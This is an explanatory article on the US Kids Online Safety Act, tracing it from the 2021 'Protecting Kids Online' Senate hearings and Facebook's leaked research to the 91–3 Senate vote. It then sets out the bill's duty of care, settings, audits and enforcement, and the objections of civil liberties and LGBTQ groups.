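# The Kids Online Safety Act: from the 2021 Senate hearings to the dispute with the House

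## How did the 2021 hearings lead to a bill that passed the Senate 91–3?

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is a United States bill that would require online platforms to take reasonable care that their design does not harm minors, whom the bill defines as people under 17. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first introduced it in February 2022. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but it has not become law.

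In 2021 Blumenthal chaired the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on consumer protection, product safety and data security. Blackburn was its ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. From May to December that year they held a series of hearings called "Protecting Kids Online", and the bill grew out of what they heard.

### The 1998 privacy law and the May hearing

The main federal law on children's online privacy is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998. It requires services that collect the personal data of children under 13 to disclose their practices and get a parent's consent first. Edward Markey, who wrote the act as a member of the House and is now a senator for Massachusetts, told his colleagues just before the 2024 vote that protection for under-13s was "all I could get in 1998" (Congressional Record, *Kids Online Safety Act*, 2024).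 He added that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, had collected over half a billion dollars in fines under the act.

The subcommittee opened its series of hearings on 18 May 2021 by asking what the 1998 law had missed. The hearing announcement, *Protecting Kids Online* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2021), listed privacy, manipulative marketing and "child safety codes" among the subjects. One witness was Angela Campbell, an emeritus law professor at Georgetown whose legal clinic had filed the first complaint about a children's website in 1996. *Written Testimony of Angela J. Campbell* (2021) described two gaps in the law.

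One gap in COPPA was the knowledge standard, the test of when a company counts as knowing that a user is a child. The law applies only if a service is directed to children or its operator has "actual knowledge" that a child under 13 is using it. Campbell argued that this rewards companies for not finding out users' ages. Google had insisted for years that YouTube had no obligations under COPPA because its terms of service set a minimum age of 13. TikTok denied having actual knowledge of young children's accounts, even though it had used machine learning to classify a third of its users as younger than 14. The other gap was the age limit, since the law treats children as adults from the day they turn 13.

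Markey and Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, had a bill meant to close both gaps, called the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA 2.0. Campbell described the 2021 text as holding an operator responsible for what it knew or should have known, and extending protection to ages 13 to 15. The version that reached the Senate floor in 2024 went up to 16. Markey told the Senate that it would end targeted advertising to children and teenagers, stop companies from gathering data unrelated to why the young person went online, and give families an "eraser button" to delete what a company already holds.

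Campbell wanted Congress to address design as well as data, including features that make it hard for children to stop using a service, such as autoplay, automatic notifications and rewards. An earlier bill by Markey and Blumenthal would have restricted these features. Britain was already regulating design. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who testified at the hearing, had written the 2018 amendment that created the Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of 15 rules for services that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the services aren't aimed at them. In *Testimony of Baroness Beeban Kidron*, Kidron (2021) told the senators that companies were already redesigning their products ahead of the September deadline, for example by disabling features that let unknown adults message children. She also spoke of a "duty of care" to protect children from foreseeable risks and preventable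 harms, the premise of the draft Online Safety Bill that the British government had published a week earlier.

KOSA's central provision would later have the same name. According to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Holds Hearing on Protecting Kids Online*, the chairman called the British work "a potential model for us". He and Blackburn had also invited TikTok, which declined. The May hearing covered the problem and a possible foreign model, but no company had yet answered questions, and the evidence about harm came from outside the platforms.

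### Facebook's own research

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* published a series of articles based on internal Facebook documents, and a whistleblower approached Blumenthal's office with copies. Facebook owned Instagram and was building a version of it for children under 13. It paused that project in the last week of the month (Dang and Dave, 2021, *Facebook research shows company knew of Instagram harm to teens, senators say*, Reuters).

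On 30 September the subcommittee questioned Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety. The transcript is in the September volume of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). Blumenthal began with an August letter in which he and Blackburn had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, whether Facebook's research had ever found that its products could harm the mental health of children and teenagers. The company had replied that it was "not aware of a consensus" on how much screen time is too much, which did not answer the question.

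Blumenthal then read from the leaked research. In December 2020, Facebook staff had surveyed more than 50,000 users and found that teenagers, women of all ages and people in Western countries reported more trouble with body image and with comparing their appearance on Instagram. An April 2021 report found that a quarter of teenage girls often or very often felt discouraged about their lives, and worse about themselves, after using the app. In another survey, over a third of teenagers said they had little or no control over how Instagram made them feel. According to a March 2020 report, social comparison was worse on Instagram partly because of the app's design, as its recommendations "enable never ending rabbit holes".

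Other senators added figures. Markey said that 32 percent of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse, and that 6 percent of American teenage users traced their desire to kill themselves to Instagram. He did not make clear whether the 6 percent was a share of all those users or only of the ones with suicidal thoughts, a far smaller group. According to the October volume of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), Blackburn said at the next hearing, on 5 October, that 66 percent of teenage girls and 40 percent of teenage boys on Instagram experienced negative social comparison, and that 52 percent of the girls who did so blamed images related to beauty. The senators gave a sample size only for the December 2020 survey.

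Davis had two replies. Her first was that the press and the senators had picked out the bad half of the results. Facebook had asked teenagers who were struggling with any of 12 issues whether Instagram made that issue better, made it worse or had no effect. On 11 of the 12, struggling girls were more likely to answer "better" than "worse", and for boys this held on all 12. Her written statement gave the girls' answers on four issues:

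| Girls who reported | Better | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness in the past month | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness in the past month | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety in the past month | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | not given |

If those were the only three possible answers, the missing figure is 13 percent. It also matters which girls the percentages describe. When Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls, Davis corrected her, saying it was one in three of the girls who already had that problem.

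Her second reply was that the research "did not measure causal relationships between Instagram and real-world issues". Staff had done it, she wrote, to inform internal discussion of teenagers' worst perceptions of the app. At the hearing she said the research was "not a bombshell".

Davis was right about causation. A girl who says that Instagram made her sadder is giving her opinion about a cause, and nothing the senators quoted compared her with a similar girl who stayed off the app. The documents cannot show that Instagram raised the teenage suicide rate, and Blumenthal himself said that Instagram "didn't create this crisis". But Davis's defence is much weaker against the senators' actual complaint, that Facebook had found signs of harm and kept them to itself. Even by her own figures, about one in eight girls with anxiety said the app made it worse, and a company can know which feature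 hurts those users even if it helps most of the others.

### The test account and the whistleblower

Blumenthal's staff had also created an Instagram account for a fictitious 13-year-old girl and used it to follow a few easily found accounts associated with extreme dieting and eating disorders. Within a day, Blumenthal said, Instagram recommended only accounts that promoted self-injury and eating disorders.

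This was one account, and the staff had chosen what it followed. Blumenthal described no comparison account and no repeat of the test, so the result doesn't show how often a real 13-year-old gets such a feed. It does show that Instagram could quickly produce one for a user whose stated age was 13, and that it would respond to a slight interest in dieting by recommending much more of the same. That is relevant to a bill about design because the user had not searched for the accounts Instagram recommended.

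Frances Haugen, the whistleblower, was a former Facebook product manager who had worked on ranking and recommendation systems at several companies. She testified on 5 October that Instagram ranks posts by expected engagement, and that Facebook knew this could lead a child from healthy recipes to content promoting anorexia in a very short time. She also said the company counted users as having "problematic use", its term for something like addiction, only if they admitted both to having no control over their use and to material harm to their health or schoolwork. Between 5 and 6 percent of 14-year-olds admitted both. Haugen thought the true share was probably far higher, but she cited no measurement.

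Her main request was for full access to data for research that Facebook did not direct. She said only Facebook could see how its systems worked, and compared its regulators to a transport department that may only watch cars drive down the highway. She also warned that changes to privacy law alone would not be enough. Blumenthal said he planned to pursue disclosure of research and independent reviews of algorithms. KOSA later included both ideas, as more openness to researchers and yearly outside audits.

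### From one company to an industry

So far the case had rested on one company's documents. On 26 October the subcommittee took testimony about Snapchat, YouTube and TikTok, which had refused to take part in May, according to the title page of that day's volume of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online*. The Benton Institute's notice of the hearing, also titled *Protecting Kids Online* (2021), described its subject as how "algorithms and product design choices can amplify harms, addiction, and intrusions into privacy". KOSA rests on a similar idea. Leaked research about Instagram could justify investigating Facebook, but a general law needed a problem that the platforms shared.

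Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, appeared on 8 December at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Protecting Kids Online: Instagram and Reforms for Young Users*. By then the senators were asking about remedies. Blumenthal pressed Mosseri on whether the company would support specific proposals and told him that "legislation is coming", according to the senator's office in *Blumenthal Chairs Hearing With Head of Instagram*.

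### Two tries in committee

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced KOSA on 16 February 2022 as S. 3663. In July the Commerce Committee approved both KOSA and COPPA 2.0 at a markup, the meeting in which a committee amends a bill and votes on sending it to the full chamber. Supporters then tried and failed to get both bills into a larger package at the end of the year. Unfinished bills expire when a two-year Congress ends, so the sponsors had to start again in 2023.

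President Biden called for a law to protect children online in his State of the Union address that winter, and on 2 May 2023 the two senators reintroduced KOSA as S. 1409. On 27 July the committee added an amendment by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, on the algorithms that select what users see, then approved the bill along with COPPA 2.0. The committee had approved both bills two years in a row, as the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, pointed out in the Congressional Record (2024).

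After a committee approves a bill, the majority leader decides whether the Senate takes it up, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate. The sponsors therefore needed a large coalition, and two more hearings helped them build it. In November 2023 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, testified to another Senate subcommittee about social media and teenage mental health. In January 2024 senators questioned the chief executives of Meta, TikTok, Snap, Discord and X. By February KOSA had enough cosponsors to pass.

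The 2022 bill had 13 cosponsors, while in the week of the final vote the sponsors and Schumer gave totals between 68 and 72. The hearings do not explain all of that growth. Changes to the text explain part of it. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, told the Senate that the original bill could have permitted political censorship, and that he signed on only after it was refocused on design. Parents whose children had died also did much of the persuading. Blumenthal and Blackburn began meeting them during the 2021 investigation, and in the Congressional Record Blumenthal quotes one mother who asked early on, "When will you stop them from killing our children?" Schumer, who controlled the calendar, said that he had met such parents "over and over again".

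The bill still needed a way to reach the Senate floor. In May 2024 its supporters tried to attach it to the bill renewing the Federal Aviation Administration's authority, which Congress had to pass in some form, but this attempt also failed.

### The vote of July 2024

Schumer chose S. 2073, the Eliminate Useless Reports Act, as his vehicle. The bill would have required federal agencies to list their outdated or duplicative reports in their yearly budget documents, and had nothing to do with children or the internet. It was useful because the Senate had already passed it and the House had sent it back with an amendment, so it was waiting in the Senate as a "message" from the House. Senators cannot filibuster the decision to take up such a message, which saved Schumer a round of debate.

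On 23 July, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024), he moved that the Senate accept the House amendment with an amendment of its own, No. 3021. This would replace the text about reports with the Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act, or KOSPA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), Title I held KOSA and the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, and Title II held COPPA 2.0. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act would make platforms tell users when an algorithm uses their personal data to rank content, and let them switch to one that does not.

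Schumer filed four more amendments on the same day, each of which only added an effective date. Majority leaders do this to fill the slots where other senators could offer changes. In a speech on 25 July, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, called the bill "Pandora's box of unintended consequences" (Congressional Record, 2024). He asked for unanimous consent for his amendment No. 3085, but the package went forward without the amendment.

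Later that day the Senate voted 86–1 to end debate. Paul cast the only no vote, and 13 senators were absent. The roll call is in the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024). Blumenthal then obtained consent to treat the remaining debate time as used up and to hold the final vote on 30 July.

The Senate passed the bill 91–3 that day. The Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act* (2024) lists the three no votes as Paul, Mike Lee (R-Utah) and Ron Wyden (D-Oregon); six senators did not vote. Lee had missed the vote to end debate five days earlier. Wyden had voted to end debate, and Van Hollen had just thanked him for helping to improve the bill.

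Senators voted once on the whole package, so the 91 votes do not measure support for KOSA alone. KOSA might have drawn fewer votes without the privacy bill, although its long list of cosponsors suggests that it would still have passed comfortably. Because the Senate had answered a House amendment with a new text, S. 2073 went back to the House, which would have to agree before the president could sign it. Warburton and Godoy (2024) reported in *US Senate passes major online child safety reforms, House fate unclear* that the House had already left for its summer recess and would not return until September.

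## What would the Senate bill require platforms to do?

KOSA would give platforms a general duty of care when they design the features that keep minors online. It would also give them specific duties, such as providing protective settings, answering reports of harm and publishing yearly audits.

The bill's wording has changed since the Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024 as Title I of the *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act* (2024). Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced a revised bill, S. 1748, in May 2025. On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee amended that bill with a substitute from Blackburn and approved it by voice vote, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The amended bill keeps the duty of care and the same knowledge standard, according to a 24 August summary by the Congressional Research Service, which analyses bills for Congress.

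### Which services the bill covers

A covered platform is an online platform, online video game, messaging application or video streaming service that minors use or are "reasonably likely" to use. An online platform is a public website or app that mainly provides a forum for material made by its users, such as a social network. A video game counts if it connects to the internet and lets players create content, buy things in the game or talk to each other. Setting a minimum age in its terms of service doesn't exempt a company, because coverage depends on who is likely to use the service.

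The bill's long list of exemptions includes broadband and email providers, ordinary text messaging, video calls that people join through a link, business software, cloud storage and virtual private networks. Nonprofit organisations, schools, colleges and libraries are also exempt, and the May 2025 text added government websites. The exemption leaves open whether a college could still fall under the rules if its website uses material from a covered platform. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, raised this question in *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*.

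News and sports sites are exempt if their videos relate to their own coverage and they are not otherwise online platforms. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade group, welcomed the August amendment for excluding news media content. Streaming services that choose their own programmes count as complying if they offer a shorter set of controls, including a way to limit autoplay for minors.

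### When a platform "knows" that a user is a minor

Most of the specific duties apply only to users whom the platform knows to be minors. The bill defines this as "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". A platform has actual knowledge if, for example, a user enters a birth date that makes her 15. Knowledge can be implied if the platform never asked her age, or received a false answer, but had enough other information to tell that she was a minor. In judging this, the FTC or a state attorney general would have to rely on "competent and reliable evidence", consider all the circumstances, and ask whether a reasonable and prudent person would have known that the particular user was a minor.

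This partly closes the gap that Campbell described in 2021, which let companies avoid COPPA by not finding out how old their users were. If a platform's own software had classified a user as 14, the company would have trouble arguing that it didn't know the user's age.

The bill does not require platforms to collect more age data than they already do in the normal course of business, or to add an age gate or age verification, meaning checks by documents, face scans or similar methods. The August 2026 version keeps the clause on age verification. The Congressional Research Service says some operators might still verify ages to be sure they comply, and others might change their services for everyone.

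The bill leaves the question of how much a platform should infer from ordinary data to FTC guidance, which is due within 18 months of enactment. Most of the duties would also take effect 18 months after enactment, so platforms might not get the guidance until the day they have to comply.

The duty of care refers to harms to minors in general, and its text does not make the duty depend on whether the platform knows a particular user's age.

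### The duty of care, phrase by phrase

The Senate bill would require covered platforms to take "reasonable care" to "prevent and mitigate" a list of harms to minors whenever they create or introduce a "design feature".

Neither the 2024 text nor the May 2025 text defines "reasonable care". In ordinary negligence law it means the care that a sensible person would take in the circumstances, so a platform would not break the law every time a child came to harm. The May 2025 text added that a reasonable and prudent person would have to agree both that the platform could reasonably have foreseen the harm and that the design feature was "a contributing factor". The feature need not be the only or main cause. Evidence like Facebook's leaked research could help to show that the company foresaw a harm, even though the research did not measure causation.

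**"Design feature"** means any part of a platform that will encourage or increase how often minors use it, how long they stay or how active they are. The 2024 text gives six examples:

- infinite scrolling or autoplay
- rewards for time spent
- notifications
- personalised recommendation systems
- in-game purchases
- filters that alter a person's appearance

The listed features are only examples, so a new feature with the same effect would also count. The most contested item is the recommendation system, because its function is to choose content. By including it, the bill treats feed ranking as part of a platform's design, although the platform has no general duty to remove the videos it ranks.

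The duty to "prevent and mitigate" harm would require platforms to use reasonable care both to keep harm from occurring and to reduce it. The bill doesn't prescribe a particular fix, so a platform might change a feature, limit it for minors or drop it.

**The harms** form a closed list. The FTC could not add to it by deciding that something else was bad for teenagers. In the May 2025 text they are:

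1. eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviours;
2. depressive and anxiety disorders, but only with "objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable symptoms" and a link to compulsive usage;
3. patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage;
4. physical violence, or online harassment so severe, pervasive or objectively offensive that it affects a major life activity;
5. sexual exploitation and abuse;
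6. the distribution, sale or use of narcotic drugs, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol;
7. financial harms from unfair or deceptive practices.

Compulsive usage is "persistent and repetitive use" that significantly affects at least one major life activity, such as sleeping, eating, learning or socialising. The 2024 definition was looser and covered repetitive behaviour "reasonably likely to cause psychological distress". The 2024 list also included anxiety and depression without tying them to compulsive usage, although it required consistency with "evidence-informed medical information".

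The narrower wording leaves out a good deal of what the senators heard in 2021. Much of the leaked research concerned girls who compared themselves with others or felt worse about their bodies, and the list of harms includes neither problem. It does include eating disorders, whether or not they are linked to compulsive usage, but the duty would not cover a teenager's depression that had nothing to do with such usage.

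Other clauses limit the duty further. A platform need not stop a minor from "deliberately and independently searching for, or specifically requesting, content", or from reaching information about preventing or reducing the listed harms. The May 2025 text also bars any government body from enforcing the duty based on the viewpoint users express in speech protected by the First Amendment. The sponsors added this clause in response to critics who feared the law would be used politically.

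### How the wording moved

The 2022 bill, S. 3663, already had a section headed "Duty of care". The sponsors narrowed the bill most in February 2024, when they released a rewrite. According to *KOSA Updates Seek To Address Critics' Concerns*, an analysis from the policy institute American Action Forum, the rewrite limited the duty to design features and gave state attorneys general less power to enforce the bill.

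| Version | Harms and design features in the duty of care | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | Duty not confined to design features | FTC and state attorneys general, with wider state powers than later |
| February 2024 | Duty confined to design features | Narrower state powers |
| July 2024 | Six groups of harms; six examples of design features | FTC alone for the duty of care; FTC and states for most specific duties |
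| May 2025 | Seven groups of harms, with conditions on depression, anxiety and harassment; badges added to the examples, and recommendation systems widened to all "personalized design features" | Same division |
| August 2026 | Conditions on depression and anxiety kept; duty still applies to design features | No reported change |

### Settings, feeds and parental tools

The bill's specific duties are less open to dispute than its duty of care. A platform that knows a user is a minor must give her easy ways to limit who can communicate with her, hide her personal data from other people and restrict the sharing of her location. It must also let her limit autoplay, infinite scrolling, notifications, rewards for time spent on the platform and her total time there.

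The default for each safeguard must be the most protective option that the platform offers. In May 2025 the sponsors added an exception for a parent who chooses otherwise. Because the default depends on which options the platform offers, a company could try to offer only weak ones, though it would still have to provide safeguards that do what the bill requires. The bill also bans interfaces that have the purpose or substantial effect of impairing a user's choices about these settings.

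The 2024 text let platforms choose between two options. They could let minors opt out of personalised recommendations and still see content in chronological order, or let them limit the types of content recommended. The May 2025 text requires platforms to offer both options and display each prominently. Platforms may still tailor recommendations based only on language, city or age.

The August version would still make the most protective settings the default, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). LaCasse's *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills* also describes limits on addictive design features.

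Platforms would also have to give parents tools to supervise their children's accounts. Parents of a child under 13 could change the privacy and account settings, and the tools would have to be on by default. Parents of a teenager aged 13 to 16 could view those settings, but the bill gives them no right to change them. All of these parents could restrict purchases, see the total time spent on the platform and limit it. Platforms would have to tell young users when the tools are in effect, but would not have to show parents a child's messages, searches or browsing history. They would also need a parent's verifiable consent before a child under 13 first uses the service.

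### Reports, advertising and audits

Every covered platform would have to provide a channel for reporting harms to minors and a contact point for such matters. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly active users in the United States would have 10 days to give a substantive response to a report, and smaller platforms would have 21 days. If a report involved an imminent threat to a minor's safety, the platform would have to respond as promptly as the threat required. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the August 2026 version keeps both deadlines.

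Platforms could not facilitate advertising for narcotic drugs, tobacco, gambling or alcohol to users they know to be minors. The May 2025 text added cannabis. Platforms would also have to clearly label advertisements shown to minors, including paid endorsements by other users, which can look like ordinary posts.

The 2024 bill only required the FTC to write guidance for companies that conduct market research on minors. The 2025 version prohibits market and product research on children known to be under 13 and requires parental consent for research on older minors.

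Platforms that are mainly forums for users' content and have more than 10 million monthly users in the United States would have to publish an annual report based on an independent audit. The auditor would have access to all relevant systems and information, and would have to consult parents and young people. The report would give the number of known minors on the service and how long they typically spend there, describe the features that extend their use, and evaluate whether the safeguards work.

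The audit provisions respond to Haugen's complaint that only Facebook could see how its systems worked, but the sponsors weakened them in 2025. The 2024 text required an assessment of foreseeable risks and an account of how common harmful content was on the platform. The 2025 text instead requires information about the use of safeguards and the number of reports received. The 2024 bill also told the FTC to seek at least five studies by the National Academy of Sciences and let the agency order up to five platforms per study to supply data. The May 2025 text omits that section, so outside researchers would lose a way to get the companies' data.

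### Who could enforce it

The FTC could enforce all of KOSA. The bill treats a violation like a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, and it applies the penalties in the Federal Trade Commission Act. It sets no dollar amount of its own.

State attorneys general could sue over the safeguards, the required disclosures and the audits. They could ask a court to stop a practice, order compliance or award damages to residents of their state. They could not sue over the duty of care or base a state-law claim on a breach of it. A state would normally have to notify the FTC before suing, and it could not start a separate case against a company while the FTC was suing it over the same violation.

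Under this division, only the FTC could enforce the duty of care, the broadest and least certain part of the bill. If it chose not to, no state could do so instead. Parents and minors could not sue under KOSA, but they could still bring claims under other laws.

The August 2026 amendment does not appear to have changed these enforcement arrangements. The Congressional Research Service does not list enforcement among the differences between the Senate and House bills, and the committee's announcement mentions no change to it.

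### An example: a 15-year-old's video feed

Suppose a 15-year-old girl joins a video app with 15 million monthly US users and enters her real birth date. Autoplay is on. She watches a few videos about healthy recipes, and within days most of her feed is about extreme dieting.

The app is a covered platform, and it has actual knowledge that she is a minor. Under the May 2025 text, it has probably already broken the duty to limit autoplay by default. It must also give her prominent ways to leave the personalised feed and to exclude types of recommendation. The rule on protective defaults also applies to these controls, so on a plain reading the app should have started her on a chronological or restricted feed.

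The drift towards extreme dieting falls under the duty of care. Autoplay and the recommendation system are design features, and the bill lists eating disorders as a harm without the conditions it attaches to depression. The FTC would still have to show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, that these features contributed to it, and that the app failed to take reasonable care. Foreseeability might be easier to show, because Blumenthal's staff produced a similar feed on Instagram in 2021 and announced the result. The company could defend itself by showing that it had tested the system and taken sensible steps to stop such drift.

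The app would most likely need to stop its system from pushing one dieting video after another at a user who hadn't asked for them. It would not have to delete the videos. Adults could go on watching them, and the girl could still find them by searching. The bill also would not stop the app from showing her material on recovery from eating disorders.

KOSA would let a teenager's parents see how long she spent on an app and set a limit, but it would not entitle them to change her privacy settings. If they reported her feed, the largest apps would have 10 days to respond. An app with 8 million users would have 21 days and would not have to publish an audit.

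The FTC could sue over all of this. Her state's attorney general could sue over the autoplay setting, the missing feed controls or a late reply, but not over the failure to design the recommendation system with reasonable care.

### What platforms already offer

Platforms already offer some of these protections. Instagram makes new accounts private by default for users under 18 and lets parents set daily time limits. TikTok and Snapchat also have safeguards for users under 18, including 17-year-olds, whom KOSA would not cover. As the Congressional Research Service points out, no federal law requires these safeguards, so companies could withdraw them.

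The same summary also cites a study that found that some child safety features on some platforms do not work as described. It gives no failure rate, so it is unclear how common the problem is. KOSA would add checks on companies that already advertise such tools. Large social platforms would have to let an outside auditor evaluate whether the tools work and publish the result, and a state attorney general could sue a company that claimed to offer a required safeguard but did not provide it in practice.

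## Why do civil liberties and LGBTQ groups oppose it, and how have its sponsors answered?

Most of the argument over KOSA is about the duty of care. *KOSA Is Back. Civil Rights Groups Should Help Refine It* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, noted that the bill consists mainly of design safeguards, transparency rules and procedures, and asked critics to improve it instead of fighting it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three allied groups had already asked Congress to strike the duty of care or at least narrow it. Their *Letter For the Record for House Energy & Commerce Committee Markup* (2024), about a House bill with a similar duty, called the likely harm "too great to advance this legislation without amendment".

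### Why supporters want a legal duty

The bill's supporters no longer trust platforms to protect children voluntarily. In July 2026, 16 parents who had lost 14 children between them, aged 12 to 21, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee. They wanted a legal obligation. "Parents do not need another disclosure regime or voluntary promise from Big Tech," they wrote in the letter from ParentsSOS (2026), a campaign by bereaved families.

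The sponsors say more than 240 organisations support the bill (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Psychological Association support it. SAVE (2026), a suicide prevention group, published a letter in which mental health organisations asked the committee to approve the bill without weakening amendments. Civil rights groups are split. Patrice Willoughby of the NAACP endorsed the bill in 2024, arguing that the industry had spent 20 years doing everything it could to evade regulation (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*).

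The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group for internet users, pointed out that researchers do not agree that platforms cause mental health disorders, and that "compulsive usage" of online services has no accepted clinical definition (EFF, 2025). The psychological association itself said in its 2023 advice on teenagers that social media is not inherently good or bad for them. But the duty of care concerns particular features, not the average effect of social media. In The Hill's *Tech CEO hearing reignites debate around kids safety bill*, Janis Whitlock, a Cornell researcher on teenage mental health, said she expected the bill to have some unintended consequences but that the "risk of doing nothing seems larger".

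Some of the harms parents describe are hard to address with a law about design. Toney and Brandy Roberts lost their daughter Englyn to suicide in 2020, when she was 14. They later found that a friend had sent her an Instagram video of a woman in a simulated hanging, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blumenthal, Parents Raise the Alarm About Weak KIDS Act*. KOSA might not have covered that video because, by their account, it came from a friend, not a recommendation system. A law that kept it from her would have to regulate content, which critics fear KOSA would do in practice.

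### Would platforms remove lawful speech?

EFF predicted that companies would remove more than the duty of care requires. A large platform can't have staff read every post about anorexia and judge whether it encourages the illness or helps someone recover. If the posts stay up, the FTC may later decide that they contributed to a teenager's eating disorder, while the company loses very little by removing them all. EFF concluded that platforms would close whole forums, including some where people describe how they got through depression. It also said that a small site would be as exposed to lawsuits as Meta or TikTok and much less able to defend itself.

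EFF relies on Supreme Court cases about booksellers. In one, from 1959, the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made sellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. A cautious seller would have stocked only the books he had inspected, so the public would have lost access to lawful books too. KOSA is milder because a platform that took reasonable care would not be liable, but a company might still restrict lawful content to avoid a dispute over what counts as reasonable.

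The ACLU and its allies said the software would make things worse because it filters by keywords and associations. A filter trained to stop recommending posts tagged #thinspo, a tag for images of extreme thinness, would probably also catch posts that use the tag to condemn eating disorders. Platforms already make this kind of mistake. Brookings' *Children's online safety laws are failing LGBTQ+ youth* (2025) reports that for months in late 2024 Meta blocked teenagers from search results for hashtags such as #gay and #trans, labelling them sexually explicit, and stopped only after journalists asked about it.

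Critics also cite FOSTA-SESTA, two 2018 laws against online sex trafficking. After they passed, Craigslist dropped its personal ads, and Tumblr banned adult content with a filter that also caught pictures of boxes, tyres and socks. These responses are evidence that companies overreact to legal risk. But FOSTA-SESTA removed part of platforms' immunity for their users' posts, and KOSA would not change that immunity, so KOSA ought to put less pressure on platforms to delete posts.

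The sponsors reply that the duty covers design, not content. CT Mirror (2026) reported that Blumenthal calls the bill "content neutral". *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the 'Social Reckoning'* (Mackiewicz, 2026) quotes the sponsors as saying that it gives neither the FTC nor state attorneys general any power to sue over content or speech. Haley Hinkle, policy counsel at the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told The Hill that KOSA "is not about the existence or removal of any individual piece of content" and pointed to the exception for minors' own searches.

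The critics answer that recommending a post involves both design and content. In the ACLU letter, the four groups called personalised recommendation systems "fundamentally content delivery systems".

The strength of this answer depends on the feature and the harm. Autoplay can keep a child up late whatever the videos are about, so the FTC could judge it without watching any of them. But to judge a feed alleged to have worsened an eating disorder, someone would have to look at what it recommended. A company that wanted to fix the feed would have to sort videos by subject and show some of them less, so some people who would have found those videos useful would not see them.

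The ACLU and its allies proposed two ways to narrow the duty of care. Congress could remove recommendation systems from the definition of a design feature, or require stronger proof of what a company knew or intended when its recommendations led to mental health harms. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that signed the letter, had also proposed limiting the duty to "content-agnostic" practices such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The sponsors kept recommendation systems in the bill. Without those systems, the duty would not cover the kind of feed that Blumenthal's staff got from their test account in 2021.

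### Could officials use it against LGBTQ material?

In November 2022 more than 90 human rights and LGBTQ organisations warned Senate leaders that KOSA would put platforms under "substantial pressure" to over-moderate, while states were fighting over what young people should read. Blackburn's remarks in March 2023 also gave them a reason to worry about the bill's purpose. In an interview at an event held by a conservative Christian group, she named "protecting minor children from the transgender in this culture" as a top priority for conservatives and promoted KOSA as a way to shield children from content they were not mature enough to handle.

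Another conservative group, the Family Policy Alliance, published the video that September. Blackburn's legislative director, Jamie Susskind, replied that people had taken remarks on "two separate issues" out of context. She said KOSA was not designed to "target or censor any individual or community" and would not do so.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was more direct in May 2023, when it described KOSA as a step in the right direction and wrote that protecting children online meant guarding against "the harms of sexual and transgender content". When a critic objected, it answered, "Keeping trans content away from children is protecting kids." Both statements appear in Techdirt's *Heritage Foundation Says That Of Course GOP Will Use KOSA To Censor* (2023). Earlier, however, Heritage's *How Not To Keep Children Safe Online* had warned against giving more power to platforms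 that would probably promote gender transition.

Heritage would not enforce the law, and a court would give more weight to the bill's text than to Blackburn's remark, so the question is whether the text would let an official do what Heritage wanted. Alejandra Caraballo, a clinical instructor at Harvard Law School, told The Hill how an official might try. The official would claim that transgender content makes children more likely to be transgender, and that being transgender makes them more likely to be depressed. The official would then conclude that the content is harmful and that platforms must recommend it less.

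The May 2025 text makes this harder, because depression now counts only if linked to compulsive usage. But compulsive usage is also a listed harm in its own right. LGBTQ young people spend an average of 45 minutes more a day online than their peers, according to Brookings, so a hostile official could target an online community simply because teenagers spend many hours there.

#### Why GLAAD and others changed their minds, twice

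On 15 February 2024 seven LGBTQ groups told Blumenthal that they would no longer oppose the bill. They were GLAAD, GLSEN, the Human Rights Campaign, PFLAG National, the National Center for Lesbian Rights, the National Center for Transgender Equality and the Trevor Project. GLAAD had already told The Hill that it was neutral.

The groups changed their position because that month's rewrite applied the duty of care to design features and let only the FTC enforce it, according to the Washington Blade's *LGBTQ groups drop opposition to Kids Online Safety Act*. They wrote that the changes would "mitigate the risk" of officials using the bill to suppress LGBTQ resources. They promised only that they would not oppose the bill.

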